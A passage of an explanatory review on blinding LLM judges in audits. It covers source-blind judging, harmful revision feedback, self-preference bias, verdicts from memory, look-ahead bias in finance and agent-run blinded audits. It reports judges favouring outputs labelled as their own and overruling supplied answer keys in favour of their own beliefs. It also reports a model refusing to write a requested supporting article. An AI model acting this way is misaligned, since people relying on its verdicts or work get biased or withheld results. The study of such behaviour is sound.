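Kumar and colleagues used seven public datasets that came with a way to tell good outputs from bad ones, such as human labels or a checking program. They compared judgments made with and without the source, keeping the model, settings and rest of the prompt the same. In one dataset, the source was the user's instructions rather than a document. The source-blind judge still received a description of the kinds of error to look for.

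The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty outputs the judge flags and the share of sound outputs it passes. On a set of news summaries, the source-blind judge flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but it also flagged 80% of the correct sentences and so passed only 20% of them. Its balanced accuracy was (0.93 + 0.20) / 2, or about 0.565. A judge that flags everything or passes everything scores 0.5.

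Ordinary accuracy would hide this. If 95 of 100 outputs are sound, a judge that passes all 100 is 95% accurate but catches none of the faulty ones. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the balanced measure because it does not depend on how common faulty outputs are.

The clearest comparison used 1,100 claims from 11 collections, where people had already labelled whether a document supported each claim. Three judges had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The document helped in all 11 collections. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main judge in the study, wrongly rejected 43% of supported claims without the document and 15% with it.

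The most expensive of the three, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the document it scored 0.587, far below the lowest-scoring judge that had it. The same thing happened when the judges looked for errors in 300 answers based on retrieved passages. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged text that is wrong) with recall (the share of errors that the judge finds).

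| Judge | Without the passages | With the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

On this task, the expensive judge helped mainly when it had the passages. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore supply the source before paying for a better judge.

Even then, a larger model may not help much. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same evidence for 300 real-world claims. A 9-billion-parameter model reached the right verdict on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family did so on only 156. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

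The effect of showing the judge the source varied by task. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 for dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries of long documents, perhaps because the judge could not make good use of so much text. On translations from English into two other languages, the share of errors the judge found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when it could see the English original. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the original led the judge to focus on meaning and overlook errors in the translation itself. On average, the source helped most with errors whose evidence lay entirely outside the output, and it made detection worse when all the evidence was in the output.

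### What a judge flags when it has nothing to check

Without a reference answer, the judges in Kranti and Vajjala's experiments were too generous. The source-blind judges in Kumar and colleagues' study were mostly too harsh, flagging 73–80% of the text in answers that contained no errors. The prompts may explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues asked their judges to list defects and described what kinds to look for, and a judge that has to find defects without evidence will tend to report whatever looks doubtful.

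A prompt in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, tells a source-blind judge to look for suspiciously specific details, conflicts with well-known facts, false confidence, contradictions within the answer, and plausible inventions. These signs can flag accurate answers and miss faulty ones. In a report on test runs, "41 of 108 runs failed" looks more suspicious than "roughly a third of runs failed" because it is more specific, even though it matches the log exactly. The answer about the house extension has none of the signs, since it is an admission of not knowing.

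Searching the answer more closely does not make up for hiding the source. When Kumar and colleagues added a program that looked for contradictions between an answer's own statements, the source-blind judge raised fewer false alarms, but its recall fell from 0.648 to 0.299. The answers were mostly internally consistent and contradicted only the source passages.

It may be better to let the judge say that it can't tell. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims, their judges and a system with several roles still reached a verdict on 7–14% of the claims and declined on the rest. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, because a model can remember a fact from training, but the evidence in the prompt did not support them.

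### When a system acts on the feedback

A bad verdict in a report does limited damage if someone checks it. But many systems send the judge's complaints straight back to the model that wrote the text and tell it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 responses to instructions that contained 1,664 constraints, such as length limits and required keywords. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B revised their own responses with the instructions still in view. A program rather than a judge then counted how many constraints each response met.

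They ran the same test on factual questions and on school maths problems. The table shows the percentage of constraints met or questions answered correctly, before and after one round of revision.

| Feedback | Constraints | Factual questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| From the source-blind judge | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| From the judge with the source | 88 | 78 | 86 |
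| None, only told to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| From a program that knows what failed | 90 | 81 | 91 |

For the constraints, the source-blind judge's feedback was much worse than no feedback. Revisions based on it fixed 90 constraints and broke 331, while models that were only told to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 broken constraints as failures. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the models broke by accident while changing something else.

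The result of a revision depends on how good the work was to begin with. Let e be the share of constraints that fail at the start, f the share of those that the revision fixes, and b the share of satisfied constraints that it breaks:

change in the share met = e × f − (1 − e) × b

At the start, 16% of the constraints were unmet. Revision with the source-blind judge's feedback fixed about 34% of those but broke about 24% of the constraints that had been met, a net loss of nearly 15 percentage points. At the same fix rate, a revision does more harm than good if it breaks more than about 6% of the met constraints. Feedback has to be more accurate when the original work is better. If 95% of the constraints had been met at the start, the limit would be below 2%.

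Polat and colleagues derive a similar balance for their chemistry questions. In one case, which involved no separate judge, the balance was negative. When the models criticised and revised their own answers about formation energies, with no database to consult, they corrected 35 wrong answers and made 55 right ones wrong.

More rounds of bad feedback make responses worse. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a smaller decline for models answering questions about medical images, with average accuracy falling from 41.20% to 38.58% after five rounds of feedback from an unreliable verifier. That verifier made the opposite mistake and often approved wrong answers, so the errors remained.

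Hiding all of the user's instructions from the judge is an extreme case that few designers would choose. A more likely mistake is to show the judge the user's request but not the rules in a separate system prompt. Kumar and colleagues imitated this mistake by removing the constraints from the request before the judge saw it. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 percentage points, and two repeat runs gave almost the same result.

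On the other two tasks, factual questions and maths, the results were different. For factual questions, the source-blind judge did about as much harm as the bare instruction to revise. For maths, the bare instruction was by far the worst option, because the models changed 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. Even the judge that could see the maths problems gave unreliable feedback, though the small loss that followed could be due to chance. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, feedback based on the source improved scores on all three tasks, by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 percentage points, while source-blind feedback again lowered all three averages. A judge needs to see the source to give reliable feedback on such tasks, but some judges give unreliable feedback even when they can see it.

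When the models received only the source-blind judge's most serious complaint, the loss was still 3.8 points, down from 10.1 when they received all of the feedback.

### Material that is better left out

Some information may still be worth hiding from the judge. The news summaries came with a human-written reference summary, which many evaluation systems would pass to the judge by default. Kumar and colleagues compared all four combinations of showing or hiding the source and the reference.

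| Shown with the summary under review | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article raised precision by 0.195, but adding the reference summary cut that gain by 0.160, or 82%. A judge that relies on a reference summary, even a good one, will object to any correct sentence the summary does not cover. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a judge given both texts relies on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long article, but they did not test this explanation. A reference did help on questions with one right answer.

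Automatic scoring of translations shows a similar pattern. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, examined COMET, a scoring model that receives the original sentence, the translation and a human reference translation. They took 6,902 good translations and replaced either the original or the reference with an unrelated sentence. The wrong original lowered the average score only from 0.88 to 0.84, even though the translation no longer matched it. The wrong reference lowered the score to 0.45. Two other scoring models also reacted more to the reference than to the original, but only 1.5 and 1.3 times as strongly on average.

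A reference translation can also be more specific than the source. Gain and colleagues use the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which does not specify whose proposal it was. If the reference makes it Mohan's, a scorer that follows the reference will mark down a translation that correctly keeps the ambiguity.

Showing the judge the question can make it less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues also hid the question from a source-blind judge, its balanced accuracy on factual answers rose from 0.645 to 0.790, though they had expected it to fall. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it didn't. Seeing the question may have led the judge to think of its own answer and reject any other, but the two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

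The worst thing to give the judge is the wrong source. With passages from a different question, the judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no passages and 7.5 with the right ones. It also found 76% of the real errors, up from 61% with no passages, but apparently only because it flagged more text.

### How much of the source is enough

The argument about the house extension implies that a judge needs only enough of the source to distinguish cases with different verdicts. In that example, one sentence with a price in it would be enough. Kumar and colleagues tested how far this holds on 166 answers, picking the three source sentences closest to each claim, which came to 11% of the source.

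The judge found 90.8% of the errors with those sentences alone and 92.7% with the whole source, so it kept 98% of its recall. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Kumar and colleagues had predicted no increase, so the test failed by their own standard.

The recall figure also makes the selected sentences look more important than they are. When the judge saw the other 89% of the source without them, it still found 87.0% of the errors, but it raised nearly three times as many false alarms. A judge that objects to most statements will find most errors whatever part of the source it sees. The selected sentences helped mainly by keeping the judge from objecting to correct statements.

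Cutting the source down saves money but is seldom urgent. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the right one reduced recall by only 5 percentage points. A cheaper improvement was to number the source sentences and require the judge to cite one for each error, which lowered false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and recall by half a point. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging made it less accurate, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

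Grading rules are harder to leave out. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models grade essays from the Thai bar exam. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the grading regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer. Human examiners given both documents agreed less, at 0.36, so these figures measure consistency and are little evidence of who graded correctly. Still, models that have to guess the standard are likely to guess differently.

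### How far to trust the numbers

Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 specific predictions before the relevant runs and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the bar they had set. Fifty went in the predicted direction, 13 showed no clear effect, and 18 went the other way. Predictions of a judge's performance on individual items based on information theory did especially badly. The predictions that held were mostly simple comparisons, including the gap between judges with and without the source and the harm from source-blind feedback.

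The study deserves credit for publishing all the failures, but outsiders can't check when the predictions were made because they were stored in a private repository with no independent timestamp. Some predictions were also made after related results were known. For example, the judge's performance with the article and with nothing was already known when the reference summary was predicted to do worse than the article. Several later tests, including the one that hid only the constraints, had no prediction.

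Some results also depend on a small language model that decided whether a complaint matched a known error. On one set of 562 errors, this matcher credited the judge with finding 514 when the judge had the source and 366 when it did not. A stricter method, which only checked whether the judge had quoted the faulty text, put the judge without the source slightly ahead because it had quoted so much. No person checked the matches. The figures for the 1,100 claims and the constraints avoid this problem because they rely on existing human labels and on a program.

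Gemini 2.5 Flash did most of the judging, and all three judges are now behind the best models. Newer models may know more and so miss less when the source is hidden, but they still could not tell whether passages they hadn't seen gave the price of a house extension.

### Hiding the source from one question only

Kumar and colleagues' source-blind judges had to answer the support question without seeing the source, so their false alarms are not a reason against hiding the source for the reading question. A judge needs only the answer to report that it gives no cost for the house extension.

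Translation specialists have long made a similar division. Gain and colleagues explain that a judge can largely assess fluency from the translation alone, but needs the original to assess adequacy, which is whether the translation preserves the original's meaning. The poor results on translations out of English fit this division, since some of the errors were visible in the translation itself.

A judge can have the source and still be blinded to other information, as in the multi-role system built by Pavlíček and colleagues. Two models propose quotations as evidence for or against a claim, and ordinary code checks that each quotation appears in the passage it cites. An auditor model then sees the claim, the passages and the quotations, but not who proposed each quotation or which side it was meant to support. Code accepts a quotation only if the auditor independently reaches the same view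 of it as the proposer. Pavlíček and colleagues chose this design because of evidence that judges shift towards earlier scores, but they did not test what happens if the auditor sees the proposer's view.

Kumar and colleagues did not test how much a judge's reading improves when the source is hidden. Their results do suggest that a list of supposed defects from a reader that can't see the source should never go straight to a model that will act on it.

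## Judges that recognise the author or remember the answer

Even after an auditor deletes the author's name, the draft figure and the source from a prompt, the judge may still be able to identify all three. Writing style can reveal who wrote a text, and the judge's training data may have included the source or the figure. Inspecting the prompt won't expose either leak.

### How much an author label matters

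An author's name is only worth hiding if judges react to it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this reaction in ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model was both an author and a judge.

The models chose from ready-made sentences instead of writing their own, to keep writing style out of the experiment. Each model picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences about characters, events, settings and style, and did this 30 times. The judges first rated the 300 selections without labels, scoring each from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

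Chae and colleagues then formed 40 pairs for each judge. Each pair matched one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had rated almost equally. The judge rated both again, one at a time, with a label attributing the selection either to the judge itself or to "another language model". Half of the labels were false.

| Who made the selection | Average score when labelled as the judge's own | Average score when labelled as another model's |
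|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted the score by more than 0.4 points, while the real author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges both raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for selections labelled as another model's.

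Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals, which a model outside the experiment had rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale of 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the score for novelty by 0.24, but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12. So a label can make a judge more generous on some criteria and harsher on others. Neither task had right answers, and labels may matter less where a judge can check the work.

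Real model names can themselves affect a judge's scores. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three commercial models judged blog posts under true and false labels. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. The judges may have been responding to the models' reputations, since the label "Gemini" lowered scores even when Gemini was the judge.

### Whether deleting the name hides the author

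Without labels, seven of Chae and colleagues' ten judges still gave their own selections higher average scores than those of other models. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's harshness, and left out two judges whose scores hardly varied, the average preference for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, although a further analysis that let the preference vary from judge to judge found no reliable average preference either.

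Deleting the label was therefore enough in that experiment, but a judge may still recognise the author of ordinary prose by its writing style, which a list of ready-made sentences lacks. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave GPT-4 pairs of summaries of the same news article, one of which GPT-4 had written. It identified its own with 73.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. When they trained two weaker models to recognise their own summaries, the models that got better at it also preferred their own summaries more strongly.

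Swapping the labels gave some evidence that recognition causes the preference. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured whichever summary was labelled as theirs, even when the label was false, but the swap had no clear effect on the other set.

Later work disputes that models can recognise their own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models texts written by the same ten and asked them to choose each text's author from a list. The models were right about 10–11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those two families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' explanations suggest that they associated good writing with those families.

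Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Choosing between two summaries is easier than identifying who wrote a single text, and Panickssery and colleagues also found weaker recognition when they showed one summary at a time. The models in the earlier study may also not have been recognising anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to find their own answer chose the one they considered best. A model that did this and preferred its own summaries would appear to recognise them.

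An auditor cares more about whether the author's style changes the verdict than about whether the judge can name the author. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Five models answered the questions with a short explanation, then judged pairs of answers with no names attached. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, judges that said they had written the wrong answer were also more likely to prefer it (a correlation of 0.63).

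Replacing two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms reduced this preference. The same edit had a much smaller effect on judges that had written neither answer, so the synonyms probably worked by disguising the author rather than by making the explanation worse.

Mahbub and Feng then tried a more thorough disguise by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected the remaining preference to disappear, but it grew. Their explanation is that when the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with, which is its own. Rewriting cannot remove that preference without changing what the answer says.

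The preference may also be much smaller than early studies suggested. A judge that is unsure about a hard question will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and found that this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better, but that a harmful preference remained where the judge had itself answered the question badly. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful preference.

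Deleting names is easy and removes the effect that Chae and colleagues measured. The simplest precaution against a judge recognising its own style is to use a judge that wrote none of the texts. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family of models for judging, but warns that the bias may persist because different families learn from overlapping data.

### Reaching a verdict from memory

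Overlapping training data matters even more when it contains the answer. Suppose the log of the 108 test runs went online two years ago and several articles repeated its failure rate of 38%. An auditor gives a judge the report, hides the log, and asks what share of runs failed according to the report. A judge that learned the figure in training may read "roughly a third" and answer "38%", as it might have if it had seen the log.

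Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, show how readily a model will answer without evidence. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 500 claims and no documents. For each claim, it had to write three questions, answer them from its training, and then choose one of four verdicts. They compared the results with those from a system that used the same model but retrieved evidence first.

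| Verdict | From memory | With retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 99 | 142 |
| Refuted | 133 | 334 |
| Conflicting evidence | 33 | 12 |
| Not enough evidence | 235 | 12 |

Llama was instructed to rely on its own knowledge, which invited verdicts from memory. It still answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of the claims and gave another verdict on the other 53%. Pavlíček and colleagues' judges, given passages about unrelated claims, gave another verdict on only 7–14%, so the share depends a great deal on the model and the prompt.

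Llama's verdicts from memory matched those of the system with evidence on 31.2% of claims. When Llama refuted a claim, the system with evidence also refuted it 81% of the time, but refuting claims at random would have produced agreement nearly as often, because that system refuted 67% of all claims. For the claims Llama supported, Bakke and Heggelund's figures imply agreement on only 38 of 99.

Agreement with the other system isn't the same as accuracy. Not every verdict given without evidence comes from memory, and Llama may have rejected some claims because they sounded implausible. Relying on plausibility is as unwelcome to an auditor as relying on memory, because either way the verdict is based on something other than the material in the prompt.

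Beliefs can also influence a judge that looks for its own evidence. Bakke and Heggelund studied a system that has a model write an imaginary fact-checking article, then searches for documents that resemble it. Asking for an article that supported or refuted the claim substantially changed which documents the search returned. Llama sometimes refused to write in support of a claim it took to be false, which would bias the search towards documents against the claim. The final verdicts still changed little.

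### When the judge overrules the reference

Judges sometimes rely on what they remember even when the prompt contains the right information. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this by giving judges answer keys with deliberate mistakes. If the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the altered key might instead name the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann or someone with no connection to football.

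The judge only had to decide whether a candidate answer matched the key. For each key, it judged one candidate that matched and one that didn't. A judge that followed the key would do equally well with the correct key and the altered one, since matching two names takes no knowledge of football.

Thirteen models judged answers to four sets of questions. The effect was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows five of the judges.

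| Judge | Accuracy with the right key | Accuracy with an unrelated wrong key | Points lost with a plausible wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 13.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 22.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.3 |

The judges erred mostly by rejecting candidates that matched the altered key. A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%, about what GPT-4o scored. Llama-3.3-70B scored lower, so it must also have accepted some candidates that contradicted the key but agreed with its own knowledge.

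In another test, the altered key matched the judge's own mistaken belief. Accuracy hardly fell, which shows that the judges could follow a wrong key when they agreed with it. They followed the key least when it named a famous person, and most on questions about facts that change quickly, where a model's beliefs are probably weaker.

In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, wrong references often misled the judges. The difference may depend on how strongly the judge already favours an answer. A basic fact of chemistry appears many times in a model's training data, but the model has no stored answer to a question about how one company should account for a telephone lease.

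A firmer instruction to follow the key reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points with unrelated keys, though it helped a little with plausible ones. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any set of questions, so the problem may be much smaller in the best current models. It may also be reasonable for a judge to reject an absurd answer key, since in ordinary use such a key is usually a mistake.

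This failure matters more when the answer key is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. If a correction to the log lowers the failure rate from 38% to 33%, a judge that remembers the old figure may mark an accurate report as wrong. If a judge can stick to a remembered figure even when shown a different one, leaving the figure out of the prompt won't make the judge forget it.

### Share prices the judge may remember

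Researchers in finance have studied this leak the longest, because it can make a worthless investment strategy look profitable. To test a strategy that trades on the news, they usually run it on old headlines and calculate what it would have earned. If a language model rates the headlines and its training data extends past their dates, that data may include what happened next, a problem called look-ahead bias.

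Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tried to remove look-ahead bias by hiding which company a headline was about. They asked GPT-3.5 whether each headline was good or bad for the share price. They then simulated a portfolio that bought shares with good news, sold shares with bad news, and closed each position after a day.

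A program replaced the company's name with "Blahblahblah". It also searched for shortened names, abbreviations and up to 20 products from a Google database, because a headline about a new iPhone identifies Apple without naming it. The program still missed some clues. In one headline it removed "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left *Halo Infinite*, which identifies Microsoft to anyone who knows the game.

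GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so Glasserman and Lin could compare headlines from before and after that date. The table gives the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Headlines | Period | Names shown | Names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | During training data | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| Collected from the web | After training data | 16.3 | 11.1 |
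| Reuters, large companies | During training data | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Reuters, large companies | After training data | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Returns in the period that the training data covered rose when the names were removed, although only the difference for Reuters headlines in that period was statistically significant. If remembered share prices were the main problem, returns should have fallen.

Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a "distraction effect", in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the headline. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 rated the news as bad for Allergan with the name visible and good with it removed. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first but fell when the deal collapsed six months later. The negative rating may have reflected GPT-3.5's memory of the collapse, which was no help in predicting the next day's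 price.

Three things can therefore change when the name disappears. Let L be the return that came from remembering the outcome, I the return that came from legitimate information lost with the name, and D the return that distraction had cost. If removal works completely, then:

return with names − return without names = L + I − D

For the Reuters headlines in the training period, the difference is about −3.1 basis points, so distraction must have had a larger effect than memory and lost information combined. L could still have been large, provided D was even larger. If GPT-3.5 could still guess many of the companies, the comparison also excludes whatever the model remembered about them.

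### Rewriting until nobody can guess the company

In "entity neutering", a method from Engelberg and colleagues, one language model masks every term in an article that might identify the company and paraphrases the text. An independent model then tries to name the company. If it succeeds, the first model masks and paraphrases again, until the independent model fails.

They applied this to more than 500,000 financial news articles. Afterwards, ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than chance. Checking with other models is sensible because a procedure that stops at the first failed guess will sometimes stop after an unlucky guess, when the company is still identifiable.

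Among the articles that the models could not identify, ratings of the original and the rewritten text agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well. Engelberg and colleagues treat the remaining difference as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. In the notation above, this holds only if D is no larger than I. Glasserman and Lin's results suggest that distraction can do more harm than the loss of information, in which case the difference will be smaller than the look-ahead bias.

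Longer documents may lose more information when anonymised. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, compared original and anonymised transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. The loss was more widespread and more severe than the look-ahead bias that anonymisation was meant to prevent. It was worst when they removed numbers and the names of objects, and in transcripts with a lot of company-specific detail.

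An auditor faces the same difficulty with the failed runs. The name of the tested system can be replaced with little loss. But if the log is well known, the number of runs and the dates may also identify it, and a report without its numbers contains nothing a judge could check.

Swapping details is an alternative to deleting them. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) exchanges names between earnings calls, so the text still reads naturally but no longer points to the real company. Swapping distorts some of the meaning, and it could introduce a new distraction, since the model also has associations with the borrowed name.

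### Checking whether the blinding held

The most direct check is to ask the judge for the hidden information. In the failed-runs example, the auditor would give the judge the system's name and the date, but not the report or the log, and ask for the failure rate. If the answer is 38%, the judge already has the figure.

*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* does this with share prices. The model receives only a company's name and a date, and must say whether the price went up or down, or answer "unknown". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares surged, it gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures how readily the model answers from memory, and comparing its answers with real prices shows whether those memories are accurate.

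The next step of the test is to check whether those memories affect the model's work. According to a conference *Discussion* of the results, the model's ratings of news predicted returns more strongly where it had a stronger tendency to answer from memory. An increase of one standard deviation in that tendency raised the effect by about 32%. For events after the training data ended, the link was no longer significant, although the ratings still had some predictive value. This is better evidence that memory affects the ratings than a correct guess alone, because a judge can know a figure without using it.

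When the judge has to choose from a list, its score needs correcting for luck. Suppose it recognises a share r of the texts and guesses evenly among k options for the rest. Its hit rate g and the share it recognises are then:

g = r + (1 − r) / k

r = (g − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

GPT-4 scored 73.5% on pairs of summaries, which corresponds to recognising 47% of them and guessing the rest. Bai and colleagues report 10.9% for one set of texts, with ten options to choose from, which corresponds to recognising 1%.

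A failed guess is weaker evidence than a successful one, partly because the judge may avoid giving a definite answer. In Bai and colleagues' study, GPT-5 leaned towards denying authorship because it wasn't certain. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 rarely identified any single summary as its own, even when it had written it. Forcing a choice reduces this problem, but a clue could still affect the verdict without being strong enough to support a guess. In *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues had language models rewrite texts to remove their positive or negative sentiment, but statistical classifiers could still detect the original sentiment.

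An auditor can check whether a judge relies on memory during the task itself by altering a value in the text. For example, the auditor changes "roughly a third of runs failed" to "roughly half" and asks what share the text gives. A judge that reads the text will answer "about half", while one that relies on memory may say 38% or a third. The answer key experiment used the same principle. The test is less convincing where the text is vague, which is where a judge is most likely to rely on memory. The altered number may also contradict the rest of the report, and a judge that notices this may behave differently than it would with the original.

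Two groups have tried to suppress the memory while the model answers, without retraining it. Merchant and Levy, in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, steer a large model with two small ones, one trained on the information to forget and the other on the information to keep. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, search for a prompt that activates the model's memories of past markets and use it to counteract them. Anyone using either method needs some idea of what the model should forget, and an auditor would still have to test whether anything remained.

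The safest material is newer than the judge's training data. A private log from last week can't be in that data, so in many audits of unpublished work the judge can't have memorised the specific figure. It may still have learned what failure rates are typical for such systems, just as GPT-3.5 had general information about companies whose latest news was not in its training data. If the judge can search the web, it may also find the figure there. Recent material is also scarce. Glasserman and Lin had about 1,700 trading days within the training period and only 314 after it, which made the later comparisons less certain.

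The protection is also temporary, because the next model may learn the log in training once it is public. An auditor who upgrades the judge will have to repeat the check.

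## Blinded audits carried out by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with tools for opening files, running programs and searching the web. Unlike a judge that has only its prompt, it can look for information the auditor left out. In three audits from 2026, language models read large amounts of material with something hidden from them, and in two of the three the models were agents that could browse. None of the audits repeated its readings without the blinding, so they show how auditors can blind such models in practice, but not how much difference it makes.

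### Two readings of 600 answers

Żatuchin (2026), in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, studied how many times one has to ask a model the same question before it stops naming new brands. The study asked six models 50 questions, such as "What is the best CRM for small businesses?", 15 times each. To count the brands in the 4,500 answers, it used a list of names that a Gemini model had compiled from capitalised phrases. The list missed some brands. For example, a filter that removed rare words had dropped GoHighLevel, although one answer named it in a comparison table.

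To test the list, Żatuchin had Gemini 3.1 Pro read 600 of the answers twice, under two role names but with the same rules, and write down the organisations in each. The prompts contained the buying questions, the full answers and their ID numbers. They left out the existing list, the claims in the draft paper, the date and the name of the model that had answered. Each request started a new conversation with web search off, so Gemini could not look up the withheld information. This was the strictest enforcement of blinding in the three audits. Żatuchin concedes that an answer's text might still reveal which model wrote it.

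The two readings produced identical lists for 281 of the 600 answers, or 46.8%. This is a strict measure, because the answers named about ten organisations on average and a single difference makes two lists unequal. Compared name by name, the readings had an F1 of 0.908. This rose to 0.975 when different names taken from the same words in the answer counted as a match. Many of the disagreements were therefore about what to call an organisation, such as whether to use its parent company's name.

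An agent in a third role decided the final list for the 319 answers where the two lists differed, and for 81 more where they matched but a reader had noted a doubt. It saw both lists in random order, but not the original list. The original list contained 86.5% of the organisations in the final lists, and a version remade without the filter contained 88.3%.

Żatuchin does not call these figures accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was used for all three roles, so its readings could match and still share the same mistake, and no person checked them. Żatuchin also declares an interest as the head of a company that sells such audits.

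### Reading the references before the draft

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) audited the UCR archive to check whether each dataset poses a real problem. The archive is a standard collection of 128 datasets for testing programs that classify measurements taken in sequence, such as heart traces. In one case, researchers had recorded the airway pressure of pigs to detect bleeding, but the task in the archive is to identify which of 52 pigs produced each recording. The audit found artificial tasks in 52 of the 128 datasets.

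For each dataset, one agent read the original publication and drafted a record of where the data came from, quoting the most important sentences. A reviewing agent then had to fetch and read every listed reference before it looked at the draft, which makes omissions easier to notice. It marked each decisive claim as confirmed with a quotation, misquoted, not found, contradicted, or omitted from the draft.

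This design hides only the draft, and only temporarily. A written protocol sets the order, but Swelam and colleagues describe no technical barrier to opening the draft early. They also don't describe requiring the reviewer to record an answer before opening it, as sequential unmasking would. The FBI examiner in the Mayfield case also looked at the prints in the right order, but then discarded his first reading.

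Two more agents, running on Claude Opus and GPT Astra, worked out every verdict again from the records, and another agent reconciled their results. They kept the existing verdict where a record had no relevant information, so they probably weren't blind to it. The authors decided the cases where the agents disagreed or the reconciling agent had low confidence. Their description of the procedure doesn't include an agreement rate. An error that all the agents made confidently would not have reached a person.

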